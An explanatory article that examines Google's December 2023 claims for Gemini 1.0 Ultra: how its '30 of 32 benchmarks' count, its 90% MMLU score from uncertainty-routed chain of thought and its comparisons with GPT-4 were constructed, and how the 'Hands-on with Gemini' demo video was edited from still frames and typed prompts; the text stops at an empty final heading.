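# Gemini 1.0 Ultra's claim of state of the art on 30 of 32 benchmarks (December 2023)

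## What Google announced and how it counted 32 benchmarks

Gemini 1.0 is a family of AI models that Google announced on 6 December 2023. The models take in text, computer code, images, sound and video. They came in three sizes: Ultra, the largest; Pro, for general use; and Nano, small enough to run on a phone. The leading model at the time was GPT-4, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released that March. Albergotti (2023), in *Google takes on OpenAI with release of Gemini model*, called the launch an attempt to regain a lead that Google had lost.

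Pichai and Hassabis (2023) made the headline claim in *Introducing Gemini*, writing that Ultra exceeded the best existing results on 30 of 32 "widely-used academic benchmarks". Sundar Pichai is Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis runs its laboratory, Google DeepMind. Google released only Pro and Nano that day. It moved its chatbot Bard to a version of Pro and put Nano on the Pixel 8 Pro phone, and developers could build on Pro from 13 December. Ultra was still going through safety checks and further training. Google promised it to developers and business customers early in 2024, along with a new version of the chatbot, Bard Advanced.

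A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The state of the art is the best known result on a benchmark. Scores depend heavily on how testers pose the questions. In a zero-shot test, the model sees only the question. In a few-shot test, the prompt first shows a few solved examples (four in a "4-shot" prompt). A fine-tuned model has had extra training on the benchmark's own training set, which usually raises its score on that benchmark but may do little for its scores on others. With chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. With a majority vote, testers sample many answers to each question and submit the most common one. Voting can raise scores substantially. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) lists PaLM, an earlier Google model, at 56.9% on a set of school maths problems with one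 reasoned answer per problem, and at 74.4% with a vote over 40.

### The list of 32

The launch post did not list all the tests. Its charts covered 18 of them, according to TechSpot's *Google unveils Gemini AI, a direct GPT competitor amid OpenAI's internal strife*. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), breaks the claim down by kind: 10 of 12 text tests, 9 of 9 image tests, 6 of 6 video tests and 5 of 5 speech tests. The test names in the table below are reconstructed from the report's result tables, whose groups add up to 32 and match that breakdown. GPT-4V is the version of GPT-4 that reads images, Whisper is OpenAI's speech recogniser, and USM, the Universal Speech Model, is Google's own.

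| Group | Google's count | Tests | Gemini model tested | Rivals Google lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 of 12 | MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school maths), MATH (competition maths), BIG-Bench-Hard (reasoning), HumanEval and Natural2Code (programming), DROP (reading and arithmetic), HellaSwag (common sense), WMT23 (translation), MGSM (GSM8K in other languages), XLSum and WikiLingua (summaries in many languages) | Ultra | General language models |
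| Image | 9 of 9 | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures), TextVQA (text in photographs), DocVQA (documents), ChartQA (charts), InfographicVQA (infographics), MathVista (maths with pictures), AI2D (science diagrams), VQAv2 (everyday photographs), XM-3600 (captions in several languages) | Ultra | GPT-4V and specialised models, some of them fine-tuned |
| Video | 6 of 6 | VATEX and VATEX ZH (captions in English and Chinese), YouCook2 (captions for cooking videos), NextQA, ActivityNet-QA and Perception Test (questions about videos) | Ultra | Zero-shot and few-shot models; none for VATEX ZH |
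| Speech | 5 of 5 | YouTube, Multilingual Librispeech, FLEURS and VoxPopuli (transcription), CoVoST 2 (translation) | Pro and Nano-1 | Whisper and USM |

Google reported two losses, both on text benchmarks. Ultra scored lower than GPT-4 on HellaSwag. On WikiLingua it scored 48.9, below the 50.4 of Google's previous model, PaLM 2, although Ultra was given five solved examples and PaLM 2 only three. The launch charts included the HellaSwag loss but omitted the WikiLingua one.

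Two of the 32 benchmarks, the YouTube speech set and Natural2Code, a programming test that Google wrote, are internal, so they are not academic benchmarks in the ordinary sense. Private tests are useful because their items have never been on the web, so no model can have seen them in training. But outsiders cannot rerun them, and no other laboratory had published a score for Ultra to beat. Pichai and Hassabis called all 32 benchmarks widely used, but in the same post they described Natural2Code as internal and MMMU as new.

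Some press coverage went beyond Google's claim. Freethink's *Google’s new Gemini AI beats GPT-4 in 30 of 32 tests* presented the result as a win over GPT-4, but Google had compared Gemini with the best earlier result on each test and listed a GPT-4 score for only 18 of the 32. Albergotti reported that GPT-4 had led on most of the tests; in Google's tables it holds the best earlier result on 11. Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* used Google's wording. *Google’s Multimodal Challenger*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the metrics impressive "but presented in misleading ways".

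### Which rivals count

Whether a score is state of the art depends on which systems it is compared with. Nine months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had compared GPT-4 on each benchmark with both the best earlier language model under few-shot conditions and the best earlier model of any kind, including those tuned for that benchmark. GPT-4 beat every score in the first group and all but one in the second. The exception was DROP, where GPT-4 scored 80.9 and a specialised system had scored 88.4. Ultra's 82.4 was also below the specialised system's score, but Google counted DROP as a win because its text table included only general language models.

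For the image tests, Google listed both kinds of rival in a single column headed "Prior SOTA". On AI2D, that column gives 81.4% for PaLI-X, a Google model from May 2023, while Ultra scored 79.5%. On VQAv2, it gives 86.1% for PaLI-X, while Ultra scored 77.8%. Ultra therefore scored below the listed prior state of the art on two of the nine image tests that Google counted as wins.

Google disclosed this. PaLI-X had been fine-tuned on both tests, while Ultra answered zero-shot, and Google warned in the caption in *Gemini* that such comparisons are "not apples-to-apples". The warning is fair. Results in *PaLI-X* (2023) suggest how much fine-tuning helps. The same family of models scored 57.1% on VQAv2 when given only 32 examples, 29 points below its fine-tuned result. A customer who buys access to a general model gets one system for every task, not a specialist trained for each, and beating the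 specialists with such a model is a real achievement. Ultra did so on TextVQA, scoring 82.3% against 79.5% for PaLI-3, another fine-tuned Google model.

Ultra beat fine-tuned models less often than Google suggested. The Gemini Team wrote that Ultra beat several of them "for the majority of tasks", but Google's image table labels three rivals as fine-tuned, and Ultra beat one of them.

On the other image benchmarks that Google counted as wins, Ultra did score higher than the rivals Google listed. It led by 1.5 points on ChartQA (80.8% to 79.3%), by 2.5 on DocVQA (90.9% to 88.4%), by 3.1 on MathVista (53.0% to 49.9%) and by 5.2 on InfographicVQA (80.3% to 75.1%). The widest gap was on XM-3600, where Ultra averaged 58.4 and PaLI-X 45.0, both with four examples. Those averages cover seven languages that Google selected, though PaLI-X had been tested on 35.

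Google stressed MMMU more than any other image result, but the size of Ultra's lead depends on the scoring method. Ultra scored 59.4% with one attempt per question and 62.4% by majority vote over 32 answers, while GPT-4V scored 56.8% with one attempt. The launch post gave the 59.4% score, a lead of 2.6 points. In the technical report, the Gemini Team used the voted score and reported a lead of more than five points and wins in five of the six disciplines. About half of that lead came from the voting. With one attempt each, Ultra won four of the six disciplines, and GPT-4V led in business (59.3% to 56.7%) and science (54.7% to 48.0%).

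### The video tests

Unlike the image table, the video table leaves out fine-tuned models entirely. Its comparison column is headed "Few-shot SoTA", and for three of the six tests the model listed is Flamingo, which DeepMind released in 2022. Google gave both models the same number of examples, either four or zero. This makes the comparison controlled, but the Flamingo scores listed are not necessarily the best few-shot results. *Flamingo* (2022) reports scores of 65.1 on VATEX and 33.5 on NextQA with 32 examples, both above Ultra's. Even with four examples, Flamingo scored 30.8 on NextQA, compared with Ultra's zero-shot score of 29.9.

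Fine-tuned systems had scored higher still by the end of 2023. *VAST* (2023) describes a model trained on pictures, sound and subtitles together, which scored high on three of the tests, and PaLI-X had a fine-tuned result on NextQA. *Perception Test 2023* (Heyward, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public competition for Perception Test. The result for Chinese captions is much older. *VATEX Captioning Challenge 2019* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) describes a trained system, entered in that challenge, that would score 64.4 on Google's scale. The table compares these results with Ultra's.

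| Test | Ultra | Rival Google lists | Flamingo, 32 examples | Fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VATEX | 62.7 (4-shot) | 56.0 | 65.1 | 99.5 |
| VATEX ZH | 51.3 (4-shot) | none | – | 64.4 |
| YouCook2 | 135.4 (4-shot) | 74.5 | 86.8 | 198.8 |
| NextQA | 29.9 (zero-shot) | 26.7 | 33.5 | 38.3 |
| ActivityNet-QA | 52.2 (zero-shot) | 45.3 | – | 50.4 |
| Perception Test | 54.7 (zero-shot) | 46.3 | – | 71.5 |

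The captioning scores (the first three rows) use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. CIDEr scores can exceed 100. NextQA uses a measure of word similarity, and the last two tests use accuracy.

The VATEX figure of 99.5 is inflated because the model was trained directly to raise its CIDEr score, but PaLI-X still beat Ultra with 69.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. The 198.8 on YouCook2 depends on subtitles and sound, whereas Google gave Ultra 16 still frames from each clip. The best result from pictures alone that *VAST* lists is 131.2, a little below Ultra's. Ultra appears to have beaten trained specialists on ActivityNet-QA, but the win is less certain than the figures suggest because Google used a different scoring protocol from the exact-match rule in *PaLI-X*. The scoring for Chinese captions may also have differed between 2019 and 2023.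 On the four tests built from YouTube videos, Google could use only the clips still online in November 2023, so Ultra and its rivals were not tested on quite the same items.

Perception Test is the clearest case, because Google DeepMind built the benchmark and ran the competition. Each question has three possible answers. The winning entry in 2023, fine-tuned on the training set, scored 71.5%, and the runner-up scored 68.3%. Heyward and colleagues also tried a "dummy" baseline that chooses answers only by how often each one is correct. Given the whole training set, it scored 55.2%, slightly more than Ultra's 54.7%. Ultra had no such help, so it is fairer to compare it with the same baseline given no examples, which scored 33.5%. Still, 54.7% was a modest level of video understanding to present as the best in the world. General models have since passed the fine-tuned 2023 winner. *Perception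 Test 2026* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the latest competition combined three models to score 91.4%. Individually, the models scored 78% to 83%, two of them zero-shot.

### The speech tests

Google did not test Ultra on any of the five speech benchmarks. The Gemini scores in the speech table are for Pro and Nano-1, the smaller of the two Nano models. The Gemini Team wrote that "we did not evaluate Gemini Ultra on audio yet" and that they expected a larger model to do better. That statement appears in both the December 2023 version of *Gemini* and the May 2025 revision, yet both credit Ultra with "5 of 5" on speech.

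Pro's own results were strong. The four transcription tests measure error rate, so lower is better. Pro's error rate on the YouTube set was 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the better of its two rivals. The equivalent figures were 4.8% and 6.2% on Multilingual Librispeech, and 9.1% and 13.4% on VoxPopuli. On CoVoST 2, a translation test where higher is better, Pro scored 40.1 and USM scored 30.7.

The result on FLEURS, which covers 62 languages in Google's version, is the doubtful one. Pro had an error rate of 7.6%, against 11.8% for USM and 17.6% for Whisper, but Google had trained Pro on the FLEURS training set. When the Gemini Team trained the same model without that data, the error rate rose to 15.8%, which they pointed out in *Gemini* was still better than Whisper's, though it was worse than USM's.

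Google's defence of the image count does not extend to the speech benchmarks. The dispute over AI2D and VQAv2 is about which rivals to compare with Ultra's scores, but for speech Ultra has only a forecast and no scores. The forecast was plausible, since Pro did better than Nano-1 on all five tests, but the larger model does not always score higher. On English captions in XM-3600, Pro scored 87.1 and Ultra 86.4. Gemini was also trained on FLEURS's own data, an advantage that Google discounts in its rivals on the image benchmarks.

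### A recount

Google counted 32 tests and claimed 30 wins. Without the five speech tests, 27 tests and 25 claimed wins remain. If the fine-tuned image models in Google's own table count as rivals, AI2D and VQAv2 become losses and the wins fall to 23. If a win also requires an earlier result to beat, VATEX ZH no longer counts, which leaves 22. These counts rely only on the technical report.

The total falls again, to 17 wins, if the comparison includes the fine-tuned systems that Google left out of its tables. Gemini Ultra then also loses on DROP, VATEX, YouCook2, NextQA and Perception Test. The total is 18 if YouCook2 still counts as a win, on the grounds that subtitles gave the competing systems an unfair advantage. Even 17 may be too high, because a full search for specialised systems on the other tests could turn up more losses.

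Another rule, more favorable to Google, excludes every fine-tuned system but lets few-shot rivals use any number of examples. Ultra then regains AI2D and VQAv2 but loses VATEX and NextQA, and it still does not get VATEX ZH, so its total is again 22. No choice of rivals brings the total above 25. Reaching 30 requires crediting Ultra with tests that were run on Pro.

Google was inconsistent on this point. In the abstract of the December 2023 version, the Gemini Team claimed that Ultra set a new state of the art on "every one of the 20 multimodal benchmarks", which included image, video and speech tests. In the conclusion, they claimed this for "most" of them. According to Google's own tables, the number of new state-of-the-art results is 12 if the speech tests, AI2D, VQAv2 and VATEX ZH are excluded.

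## How the 90.0% on MMLU was produced and whether Ultra beat GPT-4

Google gave the most prominence to Ultra's score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the exam, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for medical licensing. The test set has 14,079 questions, a validation set for tuning settings has 1,540, and five questions per subject serve as solved examples. In the usual 5-shot procedure, the model writes out no reasoning, and testers count whichever of A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability as its answer. Guessing earns 25%, and the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020.

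Google's headline score came from a different procedure, which the Gemini Team devised and named uncertainty-routed chain of thought.

### How the method works

The procedure for each question, as the Gemini Team describe it in *Gemini*, has four steps:

1. Sample *k* answers, each with its reasoning written out. Google used 32 for Ultra and 8 for Pro.
2. Find the most common answer and divide its count by *k*.
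3. If that share passes a threshold, submit the most common answer.
4. If it does not, discard all the reasoned answers and submit the greedy answer, the one the model rates most probable when it answers at once without reasoning.

Google set the threshold separately for each model, using the validation questions, but did not publish the values.

In an invented example, a question asks for the acceleration of a ball at the highest point of its flight straight up. The options are (A) zero, (B) 9.8 m/s² downward, (C) 9.8 m/s² upward and (D) a value that depends on the ball's mass. The right answer is B, and the threshold is assumed to be 60%. If a model's greedy answer is A, a common mistake, but 26 of its 32 reasoned answers (81%) are B, the method submits B, correcting the greedy answer. If a second model's greedy answer is B, but its reasoned answers split into 14 for A, 11 for B, 4 for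 C and 3 for D, the leading share is only 44%, so the method submits the greedy answer, B. A plain majority vote would have wrongly submitted A.

### Four ways to score the same exam

Google published results for several methods, and the choice of method decides which model wins.

| Method | Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
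| 32 reasoned answers, no routing | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
| 32 reasoned answers with routing | 90.04% | 87.29% | Ultra by 2.75 |

Google itself ran GPT-4 for the last three rows. It gave no separate GPT-4 score for the third row, but the Gemini Team wrote that GPT-4 "already achieves these gains" without routing. Ultra therefore leads under one of the four methods, the one Google invented. Ultra's 2.75-point lead under that method and GPT-4's 2.7-point lead in the 5-shot test are both far too large to be chance on an exam of this length.

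Ultra's gain from routing came from questions where agreement was low, since routing and plain voting differ only on those. Ultra scored five points higher with routing than with plain voting, so its greedy answers must have been right on about 700 more of those questions than its majority answers. For GPT-4 the difference was close to zero. The Gemini Team's intuition was that reasoning may do harm when a model is inconsistent, but they did not explain why the effect should be so strong for Ultra and almost absent for GPT-4.

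Pichai and Hassabis described the method differently, writing that it let Gemini "think more carefully before answering difficult questions", with large gains over its first impression. But the model reasons about every question, and the method falls back on the first impression when the reasoned answers disagree, which presumably happens on the hard questions. Reasoning and voting alone raised Ultra's score by one point, and the fallback added another five.

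The method is still legitimate. Hendrycks and colleagues had set aside the validation questions for this kind of tuning, and GPT-4 got its own threshold. A test that allows reasoning may also reveal more about a model than one that forbids it. But the method needs up to 33 answers per question, and a chatbot's user normally gets one. Pro, the model Google released that day, scored 79.13% with eight reasoned answers per question and 71.8% in the 5-shot test, where GPT-3.5 had scored 70%.

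### The launch chart, the critics and Microsoft

In the launch post's chart, Google compared Ultra's 90.0%, obtained with routing, with GPT-4's 5-shot 86.4%. According to the caption, Google used published GPT-4 scores where they existed and ran the model itself only where they were missing. For MMLU, this meant comparing scores from two different methods, which widened Ultra's lead from 2.75 points under the same method to 3.6. The technical report printed both models' scores under each method, but its text also gave 86.4% as the previous best, although Google had itself measured 87.29% for GPT-4.

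The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Ultra was ahead of GPT-4 with only the more complex of the two prompting methods in Google's main table. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* called the chart's comparison flawed but still judged Gemini a real achievement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, found it suspicious that a score advertised as "above 90%" was 90.04%. Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* mistakenly described Ultra's test as "32-shot", but 32 is the number of answers sampled, not the number of solved examples in the prompt.

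According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied that the technical report compared the two models using the same method. Ultra was still ahead when both models used 32 reasoned answers and routing. His reply is correct and addresses the complaint about the chart, but not the objection that GPT-4 was ahead in the 5-shot test, the standard way to run MMLU.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, responded within a week; DailyAI quotes a 12 December post about the result. Microsoft had already developed Medprompt, a prompting method for medical exams. Medprompt picks solved examples that resemble the question, has the model reason before it answers, and takes a vote over several runs with the options in a different order each time. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reports that GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 89.1% on MMLU with five runs per question and 89.56%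 with 20. Microsoft then added simpler prompts and a rule for combining their answers with Medprompt's, and noted that Google had used a related idea. GPT-4 scored 90.10% with this version, called Medprompt+.

Microsoft's lead over Ultra was 0.06 points, or about eight questions, which is a tie. It is more telling that better prompting had raised GPT-4's score almost four points above Microsoft's 86.4% baseline, a gain larger than the gap between the two models under any method in Google's report. Outsiders could not yet repeat the final step, because Medprompt+ relied on GPT-4's confidence in each answer, which OpenAI did not then offer to the public.

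### The human expert line

Pichai and Hassabis called Ultra the first model "to outperform human experts" on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated the human expert score of 89.8% from the exams that supplied the questions, without testing a group of experts on MMLU. They used the 95th-percentile score where they knew it, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exam, and made an "educated guess" for the rest. The only human results they report on MMLU itself are from unspecialised online workers, who scored 34.5%.

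Ultra scored 0.24 points above the expert estimate, a margin of about 34 questions. That is less than the standard error, the amount by which a score would typically vary on a new set of similar questions. For a proportion *p* of correct answers on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.9004 and *n* = 14,079, it is 0.25 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 89.5% to 90.5%. The expert estimate lies inside that range, and nobody has measured the estimate's own uncertainty.

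The exam also contains faulty questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports a review in which 14 experts rechecked 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. Some questions were unclear or lacked context, such as one in econometrics that refers to an equation it does not include. Others had no correct option, more than one, or the wrong answer marked as correct. The experts found faults in 57% of the virology questions and in more than 20% of those on logical fallacies and college chemistry. After adjusting for the size of each subject, the paper estimates that 6.49% of the whole exam is faulty. That would be about 900 questions in the test set, about 27 times Ultra's margin over the human estimate.

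The expert estimate of 89.8% draws on results from the original exams, so experts who sat MMLU, with its wrong answer keys, might well score lower. The faults also make small differences near the top of the scale hard to interpret. When Gema and colleagues dropped the faulty virology questions, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to joint first. They also found that in law and formal logic some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, which they took as possible evidence that the models had memorised the answer key. According to The Decoder, Pichai said at the time that many current benchmarks had reached their limits.

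### The other text comparisons

Google listed GPT-4 scores for nine other text benchmarks, and Ultra was ahead on eight. *Gemini vs. GPT4*, by patrickvonplaten on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, kept only four tests, whose set-ups he considered comparable. GPT-4 scored much higher on 5-shot MMLU and HellaSwag, and Ultra scored higher on MATH and BIG-Bench-Hard by half a point or less.

The table below compares each gap with its standard error where the size of the test is known. The test sizes come from *ChatGLM* (2024), a paper on a family of Chinese language models, and *OptiMer* (2026), a paper on a training method. As a rule of thumb, a gap should be at least twice its standard error to count as more than chance. The calculation treats the two models' results as independent, but both models answered the same questions, so the true error is probably somewhat smaller. Working out how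 much smaller would require question-by-question results, which Google did not publish. The last column gives the scores *ChatGLM* reports for GPT-4 Turbo, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023.

| Test | Ultra | GPT-4 (Google's table) | Ultra's lead | Test items | Standard error of the gap | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 53.2 | 52.9 | 0.3 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 64.3 |
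| BIG-Bench-Hard | 83.6 | 83.1 | 0.5 | – | – | 88.3 |
| WMT23 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| Natural2Code | 74.9 | 73.9 | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| DROP | 82.4 | 80.9 | 1.5 | – | – | – |
| GSM8K | 94.4 | 92.0 | 2.4 | about 1,000 | 1.1 | 95.7 |
| MGSM | 79.0 | 74.5 | 4.5 | – | – | – |
| HumanEval | 74.4 | 67.0 | 7.4 | 164 | 5.0 | 83.7 |
| HellaSwag | 87.8 | 95.3 | −7.5 | about 10,000 | 0.4 | – |

Ultra's lead over GPT-4 on MATH is well within sampling error. Its leads on BIG-Bench-Hard and Natural2Code almost certainly are too, because the tests would have to contain about 44,000 and 15,000 items for those leads to exceed twice their standard errors. Even the 7.4-point lead on HumanEval is a difference of 12 problems, 122 to 110. Google also reported that Ultra beat GPT-4 by 32% to 30% on recent American competition maths, which was not among the 32 benchmarks. That test had 150 questions,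 so Ultra solved about three more.

MGSM is the benchmark most likely to show a real advantage for Ultra under equal conditions, since both models saw eight examples. A 4.5-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance on about 700 independent questions, but MGSM repeats the same problems in 11 languages, so its questions are not fully independent.

On WMT23, a translation test scored by similarity to a reference translation, the average combines two directions, and each model led in one. Ultra was ahead by 1.2 points when translating out of English (74.8 to 73.6), and GPT-4 was slightly ahead when translating into English (74.1 to 73.9).

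Ultra and GPT-4 were tested under different conditions on DROP and GSM8K. On DROP, GPT-4 was given three solved examples, while Google lists the number given to Ultra only as "variable". PaLM 2, also tested with a variable number of examples, scored 82.0, 0.4 points below Ultra.

The Gemini technical report contradicts itself on GSM8K. In the text, the Gemini Team wrote that Ultra reached 94.4% with reasoning and a majority vote, and that the previous best of 92% came from "the same prompting technique". In their table, Ultra's score is a majority vote over 32 answers, while GPT-4's comes from 5-shot reasoning, with no mention of a vote. The claim that the technique was the same is still in the May 2025 revision. GPT-4 had a different advantage. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* discloses that OpenAI included part of the GSM8K training set in the model's training data. Ultra's 2.4-point lead is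 about twice the standard error, but because of these differences it does not show which model was better at school maths.

Mowshowitz summarized the text results by averaging the eight tests for which Google also listed GPT-3.5 scores. Ultra averaged 80.1 and GPT-4 79.05. If the 5-shot MMLU scores replace the routed ones, the averages become 79.3 and 78.9.

These comparisons are with the original GPT-4 or with a version Google reached through OpenAI's API in November 2023, which its footnote doesn't identify. GPT-4 Turbo, released a month before Gemini, outscored Ultra on all four tests in the table for which *ChatGLM* lists its scores. Microsoft's researchers, without elaborate prompting, also got higher scores from GPT-4, with 68.4% on MATH and 87.8% on HumanEval against Ultra's 53.2% and 74.4%. The laboratories used different prompts, and Microsoft had an interest in the outcome, but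 wording is unlikely to explain gaps of 13 to 15 points. MMLU is an exception, since *ChatGLM* gives GPT-4 Turbo only 84.7%, close to Ultra's 5-shot score. On the text tests, Ultra was therefore roughly level with the GPT-4 of March 2023, but it was behind the GPT-4 of November on maths and programming.

### HellaSwag and contamination

Ultra lost to GPT-4 on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model reads the start of a short passage and picks the most plausible of four endings. The passages come from video captions and WikiHow how-to articles. With ten solved examples, Ultra scored 87.8% and GPT-4 scored 95.3%. Ultra was also behind Inflection-2, a model from the start-up Inflection, which scored 89.0%.

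Google suspected contamination, meaning that a model's training data included test items or close variants of them. To see how much such data could affect scores, the Gemini Team trained its models for a hundred more steps on web extracts that corresponded to HellaSwag's training set. Google had left these extracts out of Gemini's original training. Given one solved example, Ultra then scored 96.0% on HellaSwag and Pro scored 89.6%. GPT-4 scored 92.3%, also with one example.

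A hundred steps is very little training for a model of this size, so it is unlikely to have improved Ultra's common sense in general. More likely, HellaSwag scores partly depend on familiarity with the web pages behind the benchmark. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 87.8% and the 96.0% come from different set-ups, and Google did not publish Ultra's one-example score from before the extra training.

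Mowshowitz read the passage as a strong hint that GPT-4 owed its 95.3% to contamination, and added that Ultra's result would be disappointing even so. Google's experiment showed that exposure to related text can raise a score by several points, but it did not show what OpenAI had trained on. Google deserves credit for reporting the lower score in its main table when it had one that beat GPT-4's. It also dropped another test, LAMBADA, after finding problems with leaked data.

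The evidence of contamination is firmer for BIG-Bench-Hard, which Google counted as a win for Ultra. OpenAI had found parts of BIG-bench, the larger collection from which BIG-Bench-Hard comes, in GPT-4's training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its own report. Google still ran GPT-4 on BIG-Bench-Hard and listed its score of 83.1%. If leaked items raised that score, Ultra's half-point lead understates its advantage.

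The Gemini Team used WMT23 and Natural2Code to reduce the risk of leaked data, and Ultra led GPT-4 narrowly on both.

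## How the "Hands-on with Gemini" video was made

On the day Google published its benchmark claim, it released a six-minute video titled "Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI". A multimodal model handles more than one kind of input, such as text and pictures. Pichai shared the video, and Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* (2023) quotes him as saying that the best way to understand Gemini's abilities was "to see them in action". The video drew a million views in about a day, according to the technology news site TechCrunch.

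### What viewers saw

Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* describes a video with a person's hands at work on the left of the screen and Gemini's responses on the right, read out by a synthetic voice. Boing Boing (2023) described the scenes on launch day, before the controversy began. The person says "Tell me what you see" and starts to draw. The voice identifies a squiggly line, then a bird and, once the person adds water to the drawing, a duck. When the person produces a blue rubber duck, the voice exclaims "What the quack?" It is unsure what the toy is made of until the person squeezes it, and after the squeak it concludes that the duck will float.

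Later, the two play a guessing game on a world map. The person hides a paper ball under one of three cups and shuffles them, plays rock-paper-scissors, and makes hand shapes that the voice identifies as a butterfly and a dog. The voice answers immediately. Boing Boing thought Gemini would overtake ChatGPT if the public version proved as powerful.

### From footage to finished video

When Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, asked Google about the video, a spokesperson said the company had made it by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Gemini had received neither live video nor speech. Google confirmed this to the BBC, which reported it in *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

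Most of what is known about how the video was made comes from Google. The company filmed a person carrying out the tasks, took still frames from the footage and gave them to Gemini with typed prompts. It then shortened Gemini's answers and reduced the waiting time, as it disclosed in the video's YouTube description.

According to an Ars Technica article, which the trade magazine Assembly reprinted, researchers also chose the most successful interactions and edited them together. Google did not address this in the statements that reporters quoted, but it described the video as showing "some of our favorite interactions", which implies that it selected them. Google was a little more open about its next videos. Fortune (2024) reported that Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, had implied that demonstrations of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a later model, might show successes picked from among weaker attempts.

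Ars Technica reported that Gemini's voice was made with speech synthesis. Google said the person's lines were "all real excerpts from the actual prompts", which means someone read aloud parts of what Google had typed.

Google did not say in the video which model it had used. Olson thought it was probably Ultra, which the public could not yet try. In a post that Techworm reproduces, Vinyals named Ultra for only one example. In it, Gemini is shown balls of yarn and suggests things to make from them, with pictures. Google did not plan to include answers that mix text and pictures in this way in the first public version.

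### The video beside the prompts

Google published a set of prompts and outputs on its developer blog the same day. Alexander Chen, a creative director at Google, presented them in *How it's Made* (2023) as "some of the prompting approaches" behind the video, so they may not be a complete record. The table shows four scenes beside the published prompts.

| Scene | What the viewer saw | What Google gave Gemini |
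|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | A hand silently makes gestures, and the voice names the game | Pictures of all three gestures together, with the question "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." |
| Planets | The person asks whether drawings of the sun, Saturn and Earth are in the correct order | The drawings and a similar question, plus "Consider the distance from the sun and explain your reasoning" |
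| Cups | The person shuffles three cups, and the voice finds the ball | Two worked swaps with the ball's position written out, then pictures of a third swap |
| Map game | The person asks for a game idea, and the voice proposes "guess the country" | The rules of the game and a sample turn, with one wrong guess and one right one |

Chen tried the three gestures one at a time before showing them together. Gemini described the first as an open hand, the second as "a person knocking on a wooden door" and the third as a common symbol for the number two. Those are fair readings of single pictures, and recognising the game from all three takes some inference. But Gemini seems to notice the game unaided in the video, while in the published version Google had told it there was a game to find.

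For the planets example, Google typed a prompt that mentioned distance from the sun but left that part out of the voiceover. Without it, the "right order" for the three drawings could also have meant order by size or brightness. TechCrunch asked whether Gemini had got the answer wrong without that help. Vinyals later showed a version in which Gemini answered correctly without the mention of the sun, though Google had first told the model that it was an expert on planets and should consider the sequence of objects.

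The cup trick needed the most preparation. Google first gave Gemini two worked examples, starting with the ball under cup 3. It showed pictures of cups 2 and 3 changing places and wrote the result as "empty, ball, empty". It did the same for cups 1 and 2, with the result "ball, empty, empty". Google then showed pictures of a third swap and left the text blank for Gemini to fill in. Gemini correctly identified the swap as "1 and 3" and gave the new position as "empty, empty, ball".

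Chen admitted that Gemini did not always succeed, but gave no success rate. He said it sometimes failed on decoy swaps, in which two empty cups change places and the ball stays where it was. A model that fails on these may be continuing the pattern of the examples, in which the ball moves every time, instead of tracking the ball.

The map game is the hardest scene to reconcile with Google's account. In the video, the BBC notes, the person asks Gemini to "come up with a game idea". In the blog post, the idea is Chen's, and the prompt gives Gemini the rules and a sample turn about Greenland. The BBC concluded that Gemini had not invented the game. But Google said the voiceover consisted of real prompts that had produced the answers that follow them. Both statements can be true only if Google used another prompt for this scene that the post does not include.

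Some scenes in the video have no published prompts. TechCrunch began to doubt the duck sequence, noting that the post did not explain it. According to the BBC, Google showed Gemini a still picture of the toy duck and asked what it was made of, then typed that the duck squeaked when squeezed. The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023) reports that Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, described the duck drawing as research that was not yet part of any product.

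### What Google disclosed, and where

Pixel Envy and the law firm Kelley Drye between them record four disclosures:

- In the opening text on screen, Google wrote that it had been testing Gemini by "showing it a series of images" and asking it to reason about them.
- Also on screen at the start was the line "Sequences shortened throughout".
- In the YouTube description, below the "more" button, Google wrote that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity". Latency is the delay before an answer.
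- Next to that note was a link to Chen's post.

Viewers who read only the on-screen text could learn that Google had shortened the sequences and used images, but not that it had typed the prompts or added the voices afterwards. Pixel Envy's writer accepted that Google had not lied in the most literal sense, but felt "cheated" after taking the video for a real session played faster. Even Chen's post does not mention the voices, so readers have to infer from the typed prompts that there was no spoken conversation. BGR noted that Google gave the fuller explanation to reporters but did not then add it to the YouTube clip.

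### Which parts were real

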